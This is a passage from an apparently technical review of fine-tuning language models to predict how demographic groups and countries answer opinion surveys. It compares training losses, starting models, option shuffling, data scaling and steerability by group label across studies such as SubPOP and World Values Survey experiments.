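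Some of these runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In the form that Skobelev and colleagues give, DPO's optimum is the starting model's probabilities multiplied by an exponential function of a reward, so the result needn't match the human shares even with unlimited data. The runs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning also lost spread, which the objective can't explain if the training answers were representative. Too little training or the way answers were drawn from the model could be the cause. Taking the most likely answer for each person makes a group look too uniform even when the underlying probabilities are correct.

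### Which loss works best?

The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the human shares, −Σ hᵢ ln hᵢ. In the newspaper example, the cross-entropy is 1.736 and the entropy is 1.280, so the KL divergence is 0.456. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so the two losses have identical gradients when both use the shares as targets. Jo trained on OpinionQA with cross-entropy and explicit shares, while Suh and colleagues trained with KL, so they minimised equivalent losses, provided both computed the probabilities over the same tokens.

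Cao and colleagues report a clear difference between training losses. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct separately with each of four losses and scored the results by one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better, on five combinations of countries and questions from the World Values Survey. The average score was 0.823 with KL divergence, 0.778 with cross-entropy, 0.771 with Jensen-Shannon and 0.756 with Wasserstein. The model scored 0.613 before fine-tuning.

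The cause of the 0.045 gap between KL and cross-entropy is unknown because the paper doesn't describe how the cross-entropy targets were built. Cross-entropy is usually computed against a single correct answer. If the targets were each country's most popular answers, the experiment compared two kinds of target rather than two losses. The gradients would also differ if one loss was computed over the answer letters and the other over the whole vocabulary, or if the training settings were different. Whatever the cause, the result is not evidence that KL is a better loss than cross-entropy with the same response shares as targets.

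Suh and colleagues compared KL and Wasserstein losses by training Llama-2-7B on 90% of OpinionQA and testing it on the remaining 10%. Both losses led to similar Wasserstein distances, but the model trained with the Wasserstein loss had a higher KL divergence. They chose KL for their main experiments because it also works for questions whose options have no order.

The two teams' findings conflict less than they seem to. Cao and colleagues compared the losses only on the Jensen-Shannon score, which, like KL, ignores the order of the options. A model trained on Wasserstein distance could match the KL-trained model on Wasserstein distance and still have a worse Jensen-Shannon score. But that can't explain why training on the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave a worse Jensen-Shannon score than training on KL.

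A likely reason is that the instruction-tuned starting model is overconfident. Suppose it predicts 0.997 for A and 0.001 for each of the other three options, while the real shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The KL gradient on A's logit is then 0.997 − 0.4, or about 0.6. The Wasserstein gradient, measured in scale steps, is about 0.006, and the Jensen-Shannon gradient is about 0.007. Because of the softmax, the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon gradients on each option's logit contain that option's predicted share as a factor, so the logit of an option with almost no predicted probability hardly affects the loss, however popular the option is. With KL, this factor cancels.

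Common optimisers, including the one both teams used, rescale their steps, so uniformly small gradients would do little harm. But within a batch, the questions on which the model is most confidently wrong would contribute least to the update. This would hurt an instruction-tuned model such as Llama3-8B-Instruct more than the base model that Suh and colleagues used. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which would require training both kinds of model with each loss.

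### Starting from a base model or a chat model

Suh and colleagues mostly started from base models, because earlier work had found them better at predicting survey answers. They also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which began much further from the human answers, partly because it put a high probability on one answer letter, such as A. Training removed nearly all of the difference on OpinionQA but not on the General Social Survey.

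| Llama-2-7B, Wasserstein distance | OpinionQA before | OpinionQA after | General Social Survey before | General Social Survey after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

Cao and colleagues found the opposite order with Llama3-8B on the World Values Survey. The base model's Jensen-Shannon score rose from 0.765 to 0.812, while the instruction-tuned model's rose from 0.613 to 0.823 and finished slightly ahead on all five test sets. The instruction-tuned model also had the lower Wasserstein distance, 0.067 against 0.075. The two studies used different models, surveys and groups, any of which could explain the reversal. A small difference in either direction could also be due to chance.

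Other evidence also suggests that the choice of starting model matters much less after training than before it. The seven models that Cao and colleagues trained, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 0.613 and 0.765 before training and between 0.801 and 0.826 afterwards, when larger models had no consistent advantage. An eighth model, Qwen-7B, was hard to train. Cao and colleagues suspect that its safety training is the cause, but this is doubtful because the version they list is one that Alibaba released as a base model, alongside a separate chat version.

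A base model still seems the safer choice for a new survey, given the chat model's weaker result on the General Social Survey. That advice rests on one pair of models from 2023. It is also hard to apply to the strongest commercial models, because their developers rarely release the base versions.

### Changing the order of the options

A model that has learned to favour the letter A could do well on surveys that often list the most popular answer first. To check for this, Cao and colleagues shuffled the options in their test questions, and the average score of their trained Llama3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.823 to 0.782. They consider this a minor problem because the model still scored far above the untrained version's 0.613, but the drop is about a fifth of the gain from training.

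The drop from shuffling was between 0.022 and 0.024 on the three test sets with new questions, but 0.061 and 0.075 on the two sets that combined new countries with questions from the training data. The model had apparently learned some of the training questions partly by position, for instance that the second option usually gets about a third of the answers, and shuffling made this knowledge useless or misleading.

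Shuffling also puts a scale in an unnatural order. A list that runs "not much", "a great deal", "not at all", "a fair amount" is harder to read than the original, so part of the drop may be unrelated to the answer letters. Reversing the scale would be a cleaner test because it changes the letters but keeps the answers in a natural order. Training on several orders of the same question, with each answer's share moved to its new letter, should reduce the dependence on position.

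### Other ways to train

The alternative that requires the least compute is to adjust only the temperature and leave the weights unchanged. Jo tried a single temperature for all questions and also calculated the best temperature for each OpinionQA question. The per-question temperatures brought the small Llama model's average Wasserstein distance down to 0.11, slightly better than fine-tuning's 0.13 on test questions. But finding them requires the real answers, so 0.11 is a limit on what adjusting the temperature could achieve, and pollsters couldn't use the method for prediction. Adjusting the temperature also can't change which option ranks highest. The best it can do for the reversed newspaper prediction is flatten it to equal shares, which are still 0.5 scale steps from the real answers.

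Group Preference Optimization, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses meta-learning. As Suh and colleagues describe it, the method trains a model across many groups so that, given a new group's answers to a few questions, the model can predict its answers to others. Those answers can convey things that a label such as "Republican" leaves out, but somebody must first survey the group, while a model trained on SubPOP needs only a description.

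Another approach trains models without survey answers. Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, fine-tune models on text associated with a population and then ask them survey questions. Unlike surveys, such text is plentiful and constantly updated. But Suh and colleagues point out that people who write online are not a representative sample, and that many groups have no community of their own whose text researchers could use.

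Modular Pluralism, the method with good top-answer accuracy but a poor Wasserstein distance, belongs to this family. In the version that Suh and colleagues tested, six community models each choose an answer and explain it. GPT-3.5 then selects the comment that best represents the group and uses it to assign probabilities to the options. Selecting a single comment discards most of the disagreement within the group, which probably explains much of the poor Wasserstein distance. Jo objects that the method relies on a hard-to-test assumption that each community model represents its population well.

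Spectrum Tuning also trains models on human answers, but extends the approach far beyond surveys. Sorensen and colleagues build each training sequence from a task description followed by several examples from the same source, such as one person's answers to different questions. They put the examples in random order and compute the loss only on the answers. About a fifth of the time they remove the description, so the model must infer the pattern from the examples. They train for a single pass on individual outputs instead of explicit shares, relying on the same property of cross-entropy as the equivalence above.

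They tested the trained model on GlobalOpinionQA, which they had kept out of training. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual response distributions, so lower is better.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

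Spectrum Tuning does much better than the instruction-tuned models, mostly because it starts with a base model. Its improvement over the base models is smaller. Across all seven test datasets and three models, it beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost one. It also increased the probability on valid answers from about half in the base models to over 90%, which doesn't show up when letter probabilities are rescaled.

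The type and amount of training data both mattered. Averaged over models and tasks, the divergence was 0.083 for the untuned base models and 0.069 after training on the full set of 38,800 sequences. With only 3,900 sequences it was 0.086, no better than without training. Training on 3,900 sequences from tasks that mainly test knowledge and ability raised the divergence to 0.111. Sorensen and colleagues didn't compare their general method with a model trained specifically on survey shares, so a pollster can't tell from these figures which would predict a new poll better.

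Letter-based training can't handle questions without fixed options, where an answer may take several tokens. Jo instead arranged the answers in a tree. If 30% of people say "sunglasses" and 20% say "sun hat", and both begin with the token "sun", the target for that token is 50%, and the targets for the next token are 60% and 40%. The loss is a cross-entropy at every branch, with a separate weight for the first token because every later token depends on it. On unseen *Family Feud* questions, with distributions estimated from 100 generated answers, training reduced the average total variation distance only from about 0.74 to 0.67. For about a fifth of the questions, the trained model still produced none of the answers people had given.

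## How far does the training carry to unseen questions?

Pollsters would mostly want predictions for questions they haven't asked yet. A new item on a familiar topic from the same pollster should be easier to predict than one on an unfamiliar topic from another institution. To test both kinds of change, Suh and colleagues trained four models on SubPOP and evaluated them on the contentious OpinionQA questions, most of them older, and on the 133 questions from the General Social Survey.

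### Results on OpinionQA and the General Social Survey

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance over the 22 groups, so lower is better. "Prompted" means the untrained model received the same group description as the trained one.

| Model | OpinionQA, prompted | OpinionQA, trained | Reduction | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, trained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
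| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% | 0.206 | 0.121 | 41% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% | 0.196 | 0.113 | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% | 0.187 | 0.115 | 39% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% | 0.160 | 0.096 | 40% |

Giving every option an equal share scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. A perfect predictor would score roughly the same as the resampling baseline, which is 0.031 and 0.033 on the two surveys. Even someone who knew a group's true opinions wouldn't match the survey figures exactly, because those figures come from samples. To estimate this unavoidable error, Suh and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from a survey's respondents and measured how far each sample's answers were from the survey's figures.

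With prompting alone, Llama-2-7B did only slightly better on OpinionQA than a prediction that gives every answer option an equal share. After training, Llama-3-70B had the best score, a distance of 0.094 from the real answers, which is still three times the resampling baseline. The size of the scores suggests that Suh and colleagues divided their distances by the number of options minus one. If so, 0.094 is about 0.28 steps on a four-option scale, the same error as placing 28% of the group one option away from their real answer. That is accurate enough to show a questionnaire designer which way most people lean, but not to estimate a percentage to within a few points.

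Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32–46% compared with the best alternative, but their table gives 32–40%. The 46% may instead be the share of the gap between prompting and the resampling baseline that training closed, which averaged 46.7% across groups for Llama-2-7B. For the General Social Survey they report a reduction of 39–42%, which is right if every model gets the same kind of prompt. But untrained Mistral-7B did better, scoring 0.175, when its prompt included five example questions and their response distributions. The trained model's score of 0.115 is 34% lower than that.

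The training seems to carry over to another institution's survey with little loss of accuracy. The trained models' distances are slightly higher on the General Social Survey, but so is the distance for a prediction that gives every answer an equal share, because people's answers there are further from an even split. Training closed 41–49% of the gap to the resampling baseline on OpinionQA and 47–51% on the General Social Survey. The models must therefore have learned more than patterns specific to Pew's questionnaires, at least for the few topics that the 133 questions cover.

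Model size mattered less after training than before it. On OpinionQA, Llama-3-70B led Llama-2-7B, a model a tenth its size, by 0.035 before training and 0.012 afterwards. The gap after training may understate the value of a large model, since Suh and colleagues searched for good training settings for the smaller models but not for Llama-3-70B.

The results for individual OpinionQA waves show where the training helped most. Only the results for the three smaller models are usable, because the published column for Llama-3-70B repeats figures from the table of demographic groups. The wave on guns, a topic with no wave in SubPOP, remained one of the hardest, with distances of 0.126 to 0.145 after training. Trust in science became one of the easiest, at 0.053 to 0.059. SubPOP has several waves on the pandemic, including one on Covid, scientists and religion.

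A matching topic in the training data didn't reliably help. SubPOP includes a wave on Americans and their data, yet training reduced the distance on the privacy wave by only 8% for Llama-2-13B and 9% for Mistral-7B. All three models improved more on views of the year 2050, which has no wave of its own in SubPOP, than on gender and leadership, which does. The two OpinionQA waves from 2021 improved more than average in all three models. Pew ran them during the period SubPOP covers, so opinions had less time to change, and some of the questions may have been less new to the models than they appear.

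### How much more data would it take?

To test whether more surveys would help, Suh and colleagues also trained the three smaller models on random subsets of SubPOP. With a quarter of the data, the models achieved 72–78% of the improvement they got from all of it. The distance kept falling as the data grew, roughly along a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Suh and colleagues extend this line to estimate that Mistral-7B would reach a distance of 0.07 with 25 times as much data.

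A straight line on logarithmic scales is a power law. If k is the amount of data as a multiple of SubPOP, the distance for Mistral-7B is

D(k) = 0.096 · k^(−b)

The projection of 0.07 at k = 25 gives b = ln(0.096 / 0.07) / ln 25, or about 0.098. Each doubling of the data therefore reduces the distance by less than 7%. Reaching the resampling baseline of 0.031 would require

k = (0.096 / 0.031)^(1/b) ≈ 100,000

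times the data, or more than 300 million questions.

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) counted 643,283 questions from American national surveys since 1935 in the Roper Center's archive of opinion polls. The 81,000 questions needed for a distance of 0.07 are about an eighth of that, so collecting them is perhaps possible, though many old polls repeat each other's questions or lack a breakdown by group. The 300 million needed to reach the baseline are about 500 times as many as Kim and Lee counted.

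The figure of 100,000 is only a rough estimate. The projected 0.07 is rounded to two decimals, so the true slope could imply anything from about 11,000 to 2.5 million times the data. The experiment covered only a fourfold range. A power law also keeps falling towards zero, while real scores should level off near the resampling baseline, so the final improvements would take more data than the formula implies. More of the same data will therefore improve these models slowly and won't make them nearly perfect.

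The interpretation of this result also depends on whether Suh and colleagues sampled question-group pairs or whole questions from SubPOP. They describe the samples only as random subsets of the training set. If they sampled pairs, a quarter of the data would still include nearly every question, with five or six groups for each instead of 22, so the experiment would show little about the value of new questions. If they sampled whole questions, about 800 were enough for three quarters of the improvement, which would be encouraging for anyone with a small archive of survey questions.

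### New questions are harder than new countries

Cao and colleagues designed their World Values Survey test to compare new questions with new countries. The 150 training questions cover social values, trust, the economy, corruption, migration, security and science. The 61 test questions have a new main subject, politics: 36 are on political interest and participation, and 25 are on political culture and systems of government.

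Three test sets use these political questions. One covers the training countries, and the other two cover the African and the medium-GDP countries, which were left out of training. Two more test sets use the training questions in those two left-out groups. The table averages the scores within each type of test set. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. Vicuna is a chat version of Llama 2, and the Distil-Qwen models are Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

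| Model | New questions, before training | New questions, after | Training questions in new countries, before | Training questions in new countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.867 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.745 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.876 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 0.759 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.868 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.586 | 0.781 | 0.654 | 0.886 |
| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.673 | 0.807 |
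| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.719 | 0.822 | 0.724 | 0.834 |
| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.709 | 0.820 | 0.689 | 0.826 |

After training, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.78 on new questions and 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries. When the question was new, it made no further difference whether the country was new too. The model scored 0.777 on political questions in the training countries, 0.783 in the African countries and 0.784 in the medium-GDP countries.

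Little of the training carried over to politics. This is clearest in the base version of Llama3-8B, which gained 0.093 on familiar questions in new countries but only 0.015 on new questions. The instruction-tuned version gained 0.195 on new questions, but it started much lower than the base version and finished at almost the same level. It had a problem with answer letters that training could fix without teaching it anything about politics. When Cao and colleagues had it write out the percentages instead, before the training, it averaged 0.744 on the same questions, only 0.037 below its score after training.

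Cao and colleagues say that new questions were harder for all of their models, but the Distil-Qwen results support this on only one of their two measures. In six comparisons within the same countries, these models always did worse on the new questions than on the training questions by Wasserstein distance, but they had a better Jensen-Shannon score on the new questions in five of the six.

The trained models also did better on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. Llama3-8B-Instruct improved from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten countries from the training data, and from 0.613 to 0.755 in the eleven medium-GDP countries. These scores are only slightly below its scores on the political questions of the World Values Survey. Vicuna-7B again gained much less, going from 0.690 to 0.725 in the first group of countries and from 0.668 to 0.709 in the second. Llama3-8B-Instruct identified a country's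 most common answer 56% of the time in the first group, up from 47% before training. Cao and colleagues conclude that even their best models struggle with the task, especially on unseen questions.

On the political questions, training reduced the Llama3-8B base model's average Wasserstein distance by about 14%, while base models trained on SubPOP improved by 32–40% on OpinionQA. Cao and colleagues trained on 150 questions and tested on a subject they had left out. SubPOP has more than twenty times as many training questions, and they cover many subjects, including politics. This wider range is a plausible explanation for the difference, although the models, groups and surveys also differ.

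### The same pattern in experiments and older surveys

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in survey experiments, in which researchers show people different texts and then ask them all the same questions. Their dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments. They trained models on individual answers, with each prompt describing the participant and the text they saw. They compared the predicted and real response distributions on a scale from 0 to 1.

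Three tests used Llama3-8B-Instruct. In the first, the training data included the question but not the text that participants read before answering it. In the second, it included the experiment but not the question. In the third, both the question and the text came from one of 40 experiments left out of training. The table gives Wasserstein distances.

| What was new | Before training | After training | Equal shares | Resampling baseline |
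|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text participants read | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| The question | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| The whole experiment | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.125 |

New questions were clearly harder for the models than new texts. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the models can predict how a change in the text shifts people's answers but often misjudge where those answers start. Someone who knows that most people rate the other party at 2 out of 7 needs only a small correction to predict their rating after a friendly article. This would also explain the results for countries. For a familiar question, the model has been trained on answers from 46 countries and only has to adjust for the new country, while for a new question it has to predict the whole distribution from the wording.

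With a new text, the trained model had a smaller distance than the resampling baseline, so the baseline is not a strict limit. In some experiments, the same participants saw several texts, so the model may have trained on other answers from the people whose answers it was predicting.

Kolluri and colleagues also varied how many participants' answers they used for training. The improvement levelled off at about 10% of participants, including on entirely new experiments. They suspect this is partly because their models were fairly small. But if the result holds more widely, a pollster who wants to predict answers to new questions would gain more from adding questions to the training data than from adding respondents.

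Kim and Lee measured how hard it is to predict answers to unasked questions before most of this work began. They used 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, each reduced to two possible answers, such as agree or disagree. Their system uses Alpaca-7B, an early open language model, unchanged, to convert each question into a list of numbers. A small trainable network combines these with numbers it has learned for each respondent and year, and outputs the probability that the person agrees.

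Kim and Lee scored the system by AUC, the probability that it gives a random person who agreed a higher value than a random person who disagreed, so guessing scores 0.5. When they removed a question from some years and predicted the missing answers, the score was 0.862. When they removed the question from every year, the score fell to 0.701, a result they call modest. The other language models they tried did worse on questions removed from every year, with GPT-J-6B scoring 0.661 and the much smaller RoBERTa-large scoring 0.573.

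These scores are for individuals, so they can't be compared with errors in group shares. They do show how valuable it is to have answers to the same question from other years. A method that used only the pattern of answers, without a language model, scored 0.807 on missing years. A question that nobody has answered has no such pattern, so the prediction depends on how well the language model relates the question's wording to that of other questions.

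### Learning opinions or learning to spread the answers

A fine-tuned model can improve on new questions without learning anything about the opinions involved. Chat models are usually overconfident before this fine-tuning, so just training one to spread its probability more evenly across the answers will improve its predictions on almost any survey question.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested 22 new questions, on subjects such as public transport and vacant lots, under a preregistered plan. It compared two models fine-tuned on data from 2024 and 2025 with one that was not fine-tuned. It scored the average answer and the spread separately, which makes it possible to tell the two kinds of learning apart.

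The fine-tuned models were no better than the untrained model at ranking the questions by average answer. Their rank correlations with the human results were 0.69 and 0.64, compared with its 0.71. They were better at ranking the questions by how much people's answers varied, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.43 compared with 0.31. With only 22 questions, though, a difference of this size could be chance. Their average variance was also closer to the human value of 0.10, at 0.09 for both models compared with 0.06 for the untrained one.

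A statistical test still found a difference between the simulated and human distributions for almost every question. The exceptions were two questions with the untrained model and one with the model trained on 2025 data. There were none with the other trained model. Such a test can detect small differences when samples are large, so these results don't show how large the errors were. Training mainly improved the spread of the simulated answers and did little to help the models predict the average.

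*The Limits of Simulated Societies* found that fine-tuning narrowed the spread, including on questions kept out of training. The training data contained up to 100,000 answers, but to only some of 21 World Values Survey questions. A model trained on so few questions, each repeated thousands of times, may learn their usual answers better than it learns how opinions vary in general. The two studies also used different surveys and training methods, so whether fine-tuning will correct the spread on a new questionnaire needs to be checked.

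SubPOP's results can't come only from spreading predictions across the options, because the trained models did far better than a baseline that gives every option an equal share. They must also have predicted which answers were popular on many new questions. The models had some of this ability before survey training, since Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 without it.

Jo used the small Llama-3.2 1B model to study how learning carries from one topic to another. In the main experiment, Jo randomly assigned 70% of the OpinionQA questions to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on the test questions, almost as low as the 0.12 on the training questions. A random split is an easy test because it puts questions from the same wave, and often from the same battery, in both the training and test sets.

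For a stricter test, Jo collected additional Pew questions, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and sorted them into eight topics: Covid, the environment, the culture around technology, gender, politics, trust, technology and religion. Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Training on one topic improved predictions for another in all but one case. The largest improvements were from Covid to trust, from politics to trust, and from technology to the culture around technology.

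Jo concludes that learning carries over best between related topics. This is plausible, since views on politics and the pandemic are closely connected with trust in institutions. But two of the three largest improvements were on trust questions, and the untrained model may have been especially bad at those. Temperature could also explain the near-universal improvement, since adjusting it alone could produce much of the gain in the main experiment, and training on any topic could have the same effect. To measure how much the model learns about one topic from training on another, the baseline should be the untrained model with its temperature already adjusted.

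### Effects outside surveys

A model that has learned to divide its probability among the answer letters may do the same on questions that have a correct answer. Jo tested for this with MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. In almost all of the 15 randomly chosen subjects that Jo shows, the model trained on OpinionQA gave fewer correct answers than before training and assigned them lower probability.

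One would expect training on divided opinions to lower the model's certainty. Lower certainty alone doesn't explain the loss of correct answers, because spreading the probabilities more evenly leaves the most likely answer in first place. Training must have changed how the model ranks the options. Jo suspects that learning opinions through the letters A, B, C and D interferes with other tasks that use the same letters.

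The results for *Family Feud* fit that idea. This game-show dataset has 8,714 questions, such as what people read besides books, which the model answers in words. After training on it, the same model became more accurate and more certain on MMLU. Jo suggests this is partly because the game-show questions contain everyday knowledge about people and objects, which opinion questions mostly lack. Neither explanation has direct support, since the two datasets differ in both subject and answer format.

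The effects were reversed in ordinary conversation. Jo gave each model eight prompts, such as a question about the capital of France and a request for a joke, and collected 100 replies to each. Training on OpinionQA made no noticeable difference. The model trained on *Family Feud* gave shorter replies, left about a third of its stories unfinished and usually gave the setup of a joke without the punchline.

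Much of what Jo describes as a loss of creative ability may come from the model having learned to stop early, because its training answers were only a few words long and ended with a stop marker. The fine-tuned model's jokes were more varied than those of the original model, which kept producing the same type.

These side effects appeared in one very small model, and larger models may behave differently. They matter little to a pollster who uses the model only to predict surveys. LoRA also makes them easy to avoid, because the user can switch off the added matrices for any other task.

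## Can a trained model predict groups it has not seen?

SubPOP's training data covers 22 groups, but a pollster may need figures for many others, such as Catholics or people under 30. Suh and colleagues tested their trained Llama-2-7B on 23 groups that are not in the training data. They used OpinionQA questions, so both the question and the group were new to the model.

For the 23 unseen groups, training closed an average of 43.1% of each group's gap between the prompted model and the resampling baseline. The average was 46.7% for the 22 groups in the training data. For people aged 65 and over, for example, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115. The baseline is 0.013, so training closed 0.080 of a gap of 0.182, or 44%.

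The table shows ten of the unseen groups. The last column is the trained model's distance minus the baseline.

| Unseen group | Baseline | Prompted | Trained | Share of gap closed | Distance left above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 54.8% | 0.073 |
| Aged 30–49 | 0.014 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 42.4% | 0.079 |
| Aged 50–64 | 0.014 | 0.154 | 0.101 | 37.7% | 0.087 |
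| Aged 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 43.8% | 0.102 |
| Very conservative | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 55.5% | 0.081 |
| High school graduate | 0.017 | 0.144 | 0.092 | 41.3% | 0.075 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.098 | 37.1% | 0.080 |
| Buddhist | 0.063 | 0.207 | 0.149 | 40.5% | 0.086 |
| Orthodox | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 29.8% | 0.097 |
| Other race | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 27.5% | 0.094 |

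Most of these groups are new values of a familiar trait. For example, every training prompt that asked about region listed "Midwest" and "West" as options, but the answer was always Northeast or South. Age is the only entirely new trait, because no training prompt asked about it.

The new trait, age, was no harder to predict. Training closed an average of 44.7% of the gap for the four age groups and 42.8% for the other 19 unseen groups. But age is only one trait, and an easy one, since ordinary text often mentions people's ages and the four bands have an obvious order. Military service or union membership might be harder. The training data also includes older Americans indirectly, because their answers count towards the shares for women, Protestants, Republicans and other groups.

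The model improved least on people whose race Pew records as "other" and on Orthodox Christians. Suh and colleagues suspect that the backgrounds of the "other" group are too varied for the model to infer its opinions from those of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. The Orthodox label may be unclear, since it appears in the prompt only as "Orthodox", just before "Jewish", and could also suggest Orthodox Jews. Both groups are also small, so their survey figures are noisy.

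The share of the gap closed also depends on how inaccurate prompting was. Fine-tuning closed a respectable 44% of the gap for people aged 65 and over, yet their remaining error is the furthest above the baseline of all 23 groups. Orthodox Christians do slightly better on that measure, but subtracting the baseline probably makes results for small groups look better than they are, because sampling error and model error partly cancel instead of adding up.

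None of these figures shows that the model uses the group label, because a model that predicted the national answer for every group would probably also beat prompting for most groups, whether or not they were in the training data.

### Does the group label do the work?

A model is steerable if changing the group in the prompt moves its prediction towards that group's real answers. Suh and colleagues test this with what they call intergroup disagreement. They measure the average Wasserstein distance between a target group's real answers and those of every other group, then replace the other groups' real answers with the model's predictions for those groups. If the model uses the group label in the prompt, the distance should be smallest when the prompt names the target group and grow as the named group becomes less similar to the target.

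Among real respondents, the more two groups differ in education, the more their answers differ. The fine-tuned model's predictions showed this pattern across all six education levels, although it had trained on only two of them, people who did not finish high school and college graduates. The base model's predictions did not show the pattern. Suh and colleagues report similar results for party, ideology and age, with the "other race" group as an exception.

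So the trained model does use the label, even for groups outside its training data. Whether the predicted differences are the right size is harder to tell from the pattern. Suppose that the shares for the newspaper question are again 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 among older people, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 among people under 30. A model predicts 0.3, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15 for the older group and 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.15 for the younger one. The distances, divided by three, are:

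| | From older people's real answers | From younger people's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people's real answers | 0.23 | 0 |
| Prediction for older people | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Prediction for younger people | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Each prediction is closer to the group it is meant for, so the model passes. But the two predictions are only 0.07 apart, less than a third of the real difference of 0.23.

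Real differences between groups also need to be large compared with the model's error. The trained model's average distance for the six education levels was between 0.092 and 0.106, which is an error of nine to eleven percentage points on a yes-or-no question. College graduates and people who did not finish high school may well disagree by more than that on a contentious question, but people with some college and people with an associate's degree probably don't. If two groups differ by less than the model's error, one group's real answers predict the other's better than the model does. The predicted difference between two groups can still be more accurate than either prediction if the model makes similar errors for both.

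Prompting a language model without training it on survey data seems to steer its answers very little. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested a model on Pew's response distributions with natural prompts. Replacing the entire demographic identity moved the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real answers. Race had the weakest effect, which was also the most sensitive to changes in the prompt.

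Survey training can also make a model less steerable if it uses the wrong targets. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports experiments with individual records from 124 Pew survey waves, in which training on single answers from one group reduced the model's steerability score on political questions from 46% to 31%. A second round of training, in which the model only had to recognise which response matches a stated group, raised the score to 66%. By default, the model still gave the answer of the group used in the first round to 90% of the questions.

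SubPOP avoids this problem because it pairs each question with 22 labels, each with its own response distribution. Only the label distinguishes these examples, so the model has to use it to fit them all.

### Naming the wrong country

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of the label more directly. They prompted each model with the correct country and again with a randomly chosen wrong one, and scored both predictions against the correct country's real answers. The table shows one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over their five World Values Survey test sets, so higher is better. The last column shows how much of the gain from training remains when the prompt names the wrong country.

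| Model | Untrained, right country | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 68% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 51% |
| Llama3-8B, base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 47% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 82% |
| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 90% |
| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 70% |
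| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 79% |

Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.786 even when given the wrong country, so about 82% of its gain doesn't depend on the country. On unseen questions in medium-GDP countries, that share is 90%.

The percentages vary mostly because the models had different starting points. When given the wrong country, all seven trained models scored between 0.786 and 0.796, and naming the right one added between 0.015 and 0.037. Llama3-8B-Instruct could gain a great deal just by becoming less overconfident. The base model was less overconfident to begin with, and only 47% of its smaller gain remained when the country was wrong. The percentages also depend on the score used. By Wasserstein distance, 77% of the base model's gain and 87% of the instruction-tuned model's remained.

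Naming the right country helped more on familiar questions. When Llama3-8B-Instruct predicted answers to its training questions in new countries, naming the right country added 0.055 in Africa and 0.057 in the medium-GDP countries. On the political questions it added between 0.020 and 0.032. None of the training countries is in Africa, so the model must have contained some information about how African countries compare with others. This may have come from ordinary text, or the model may have generalized to Egypt and Tunisia from Jordan and Lebanon, which were in the training data.

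The training loss helps to explain why so much of the gain doesn't need the country. Suppose G groups answer the same question, h_g is the response distribution of group g, h̄ is the average of these distributions, and a model gives the same prediction m for every group. Its average loss is then

(1/G) Σ KL(h_g ‖ m) = KL(h̄ ‖ m) + (1/G) Σ KL(h_g ‖ h̄)

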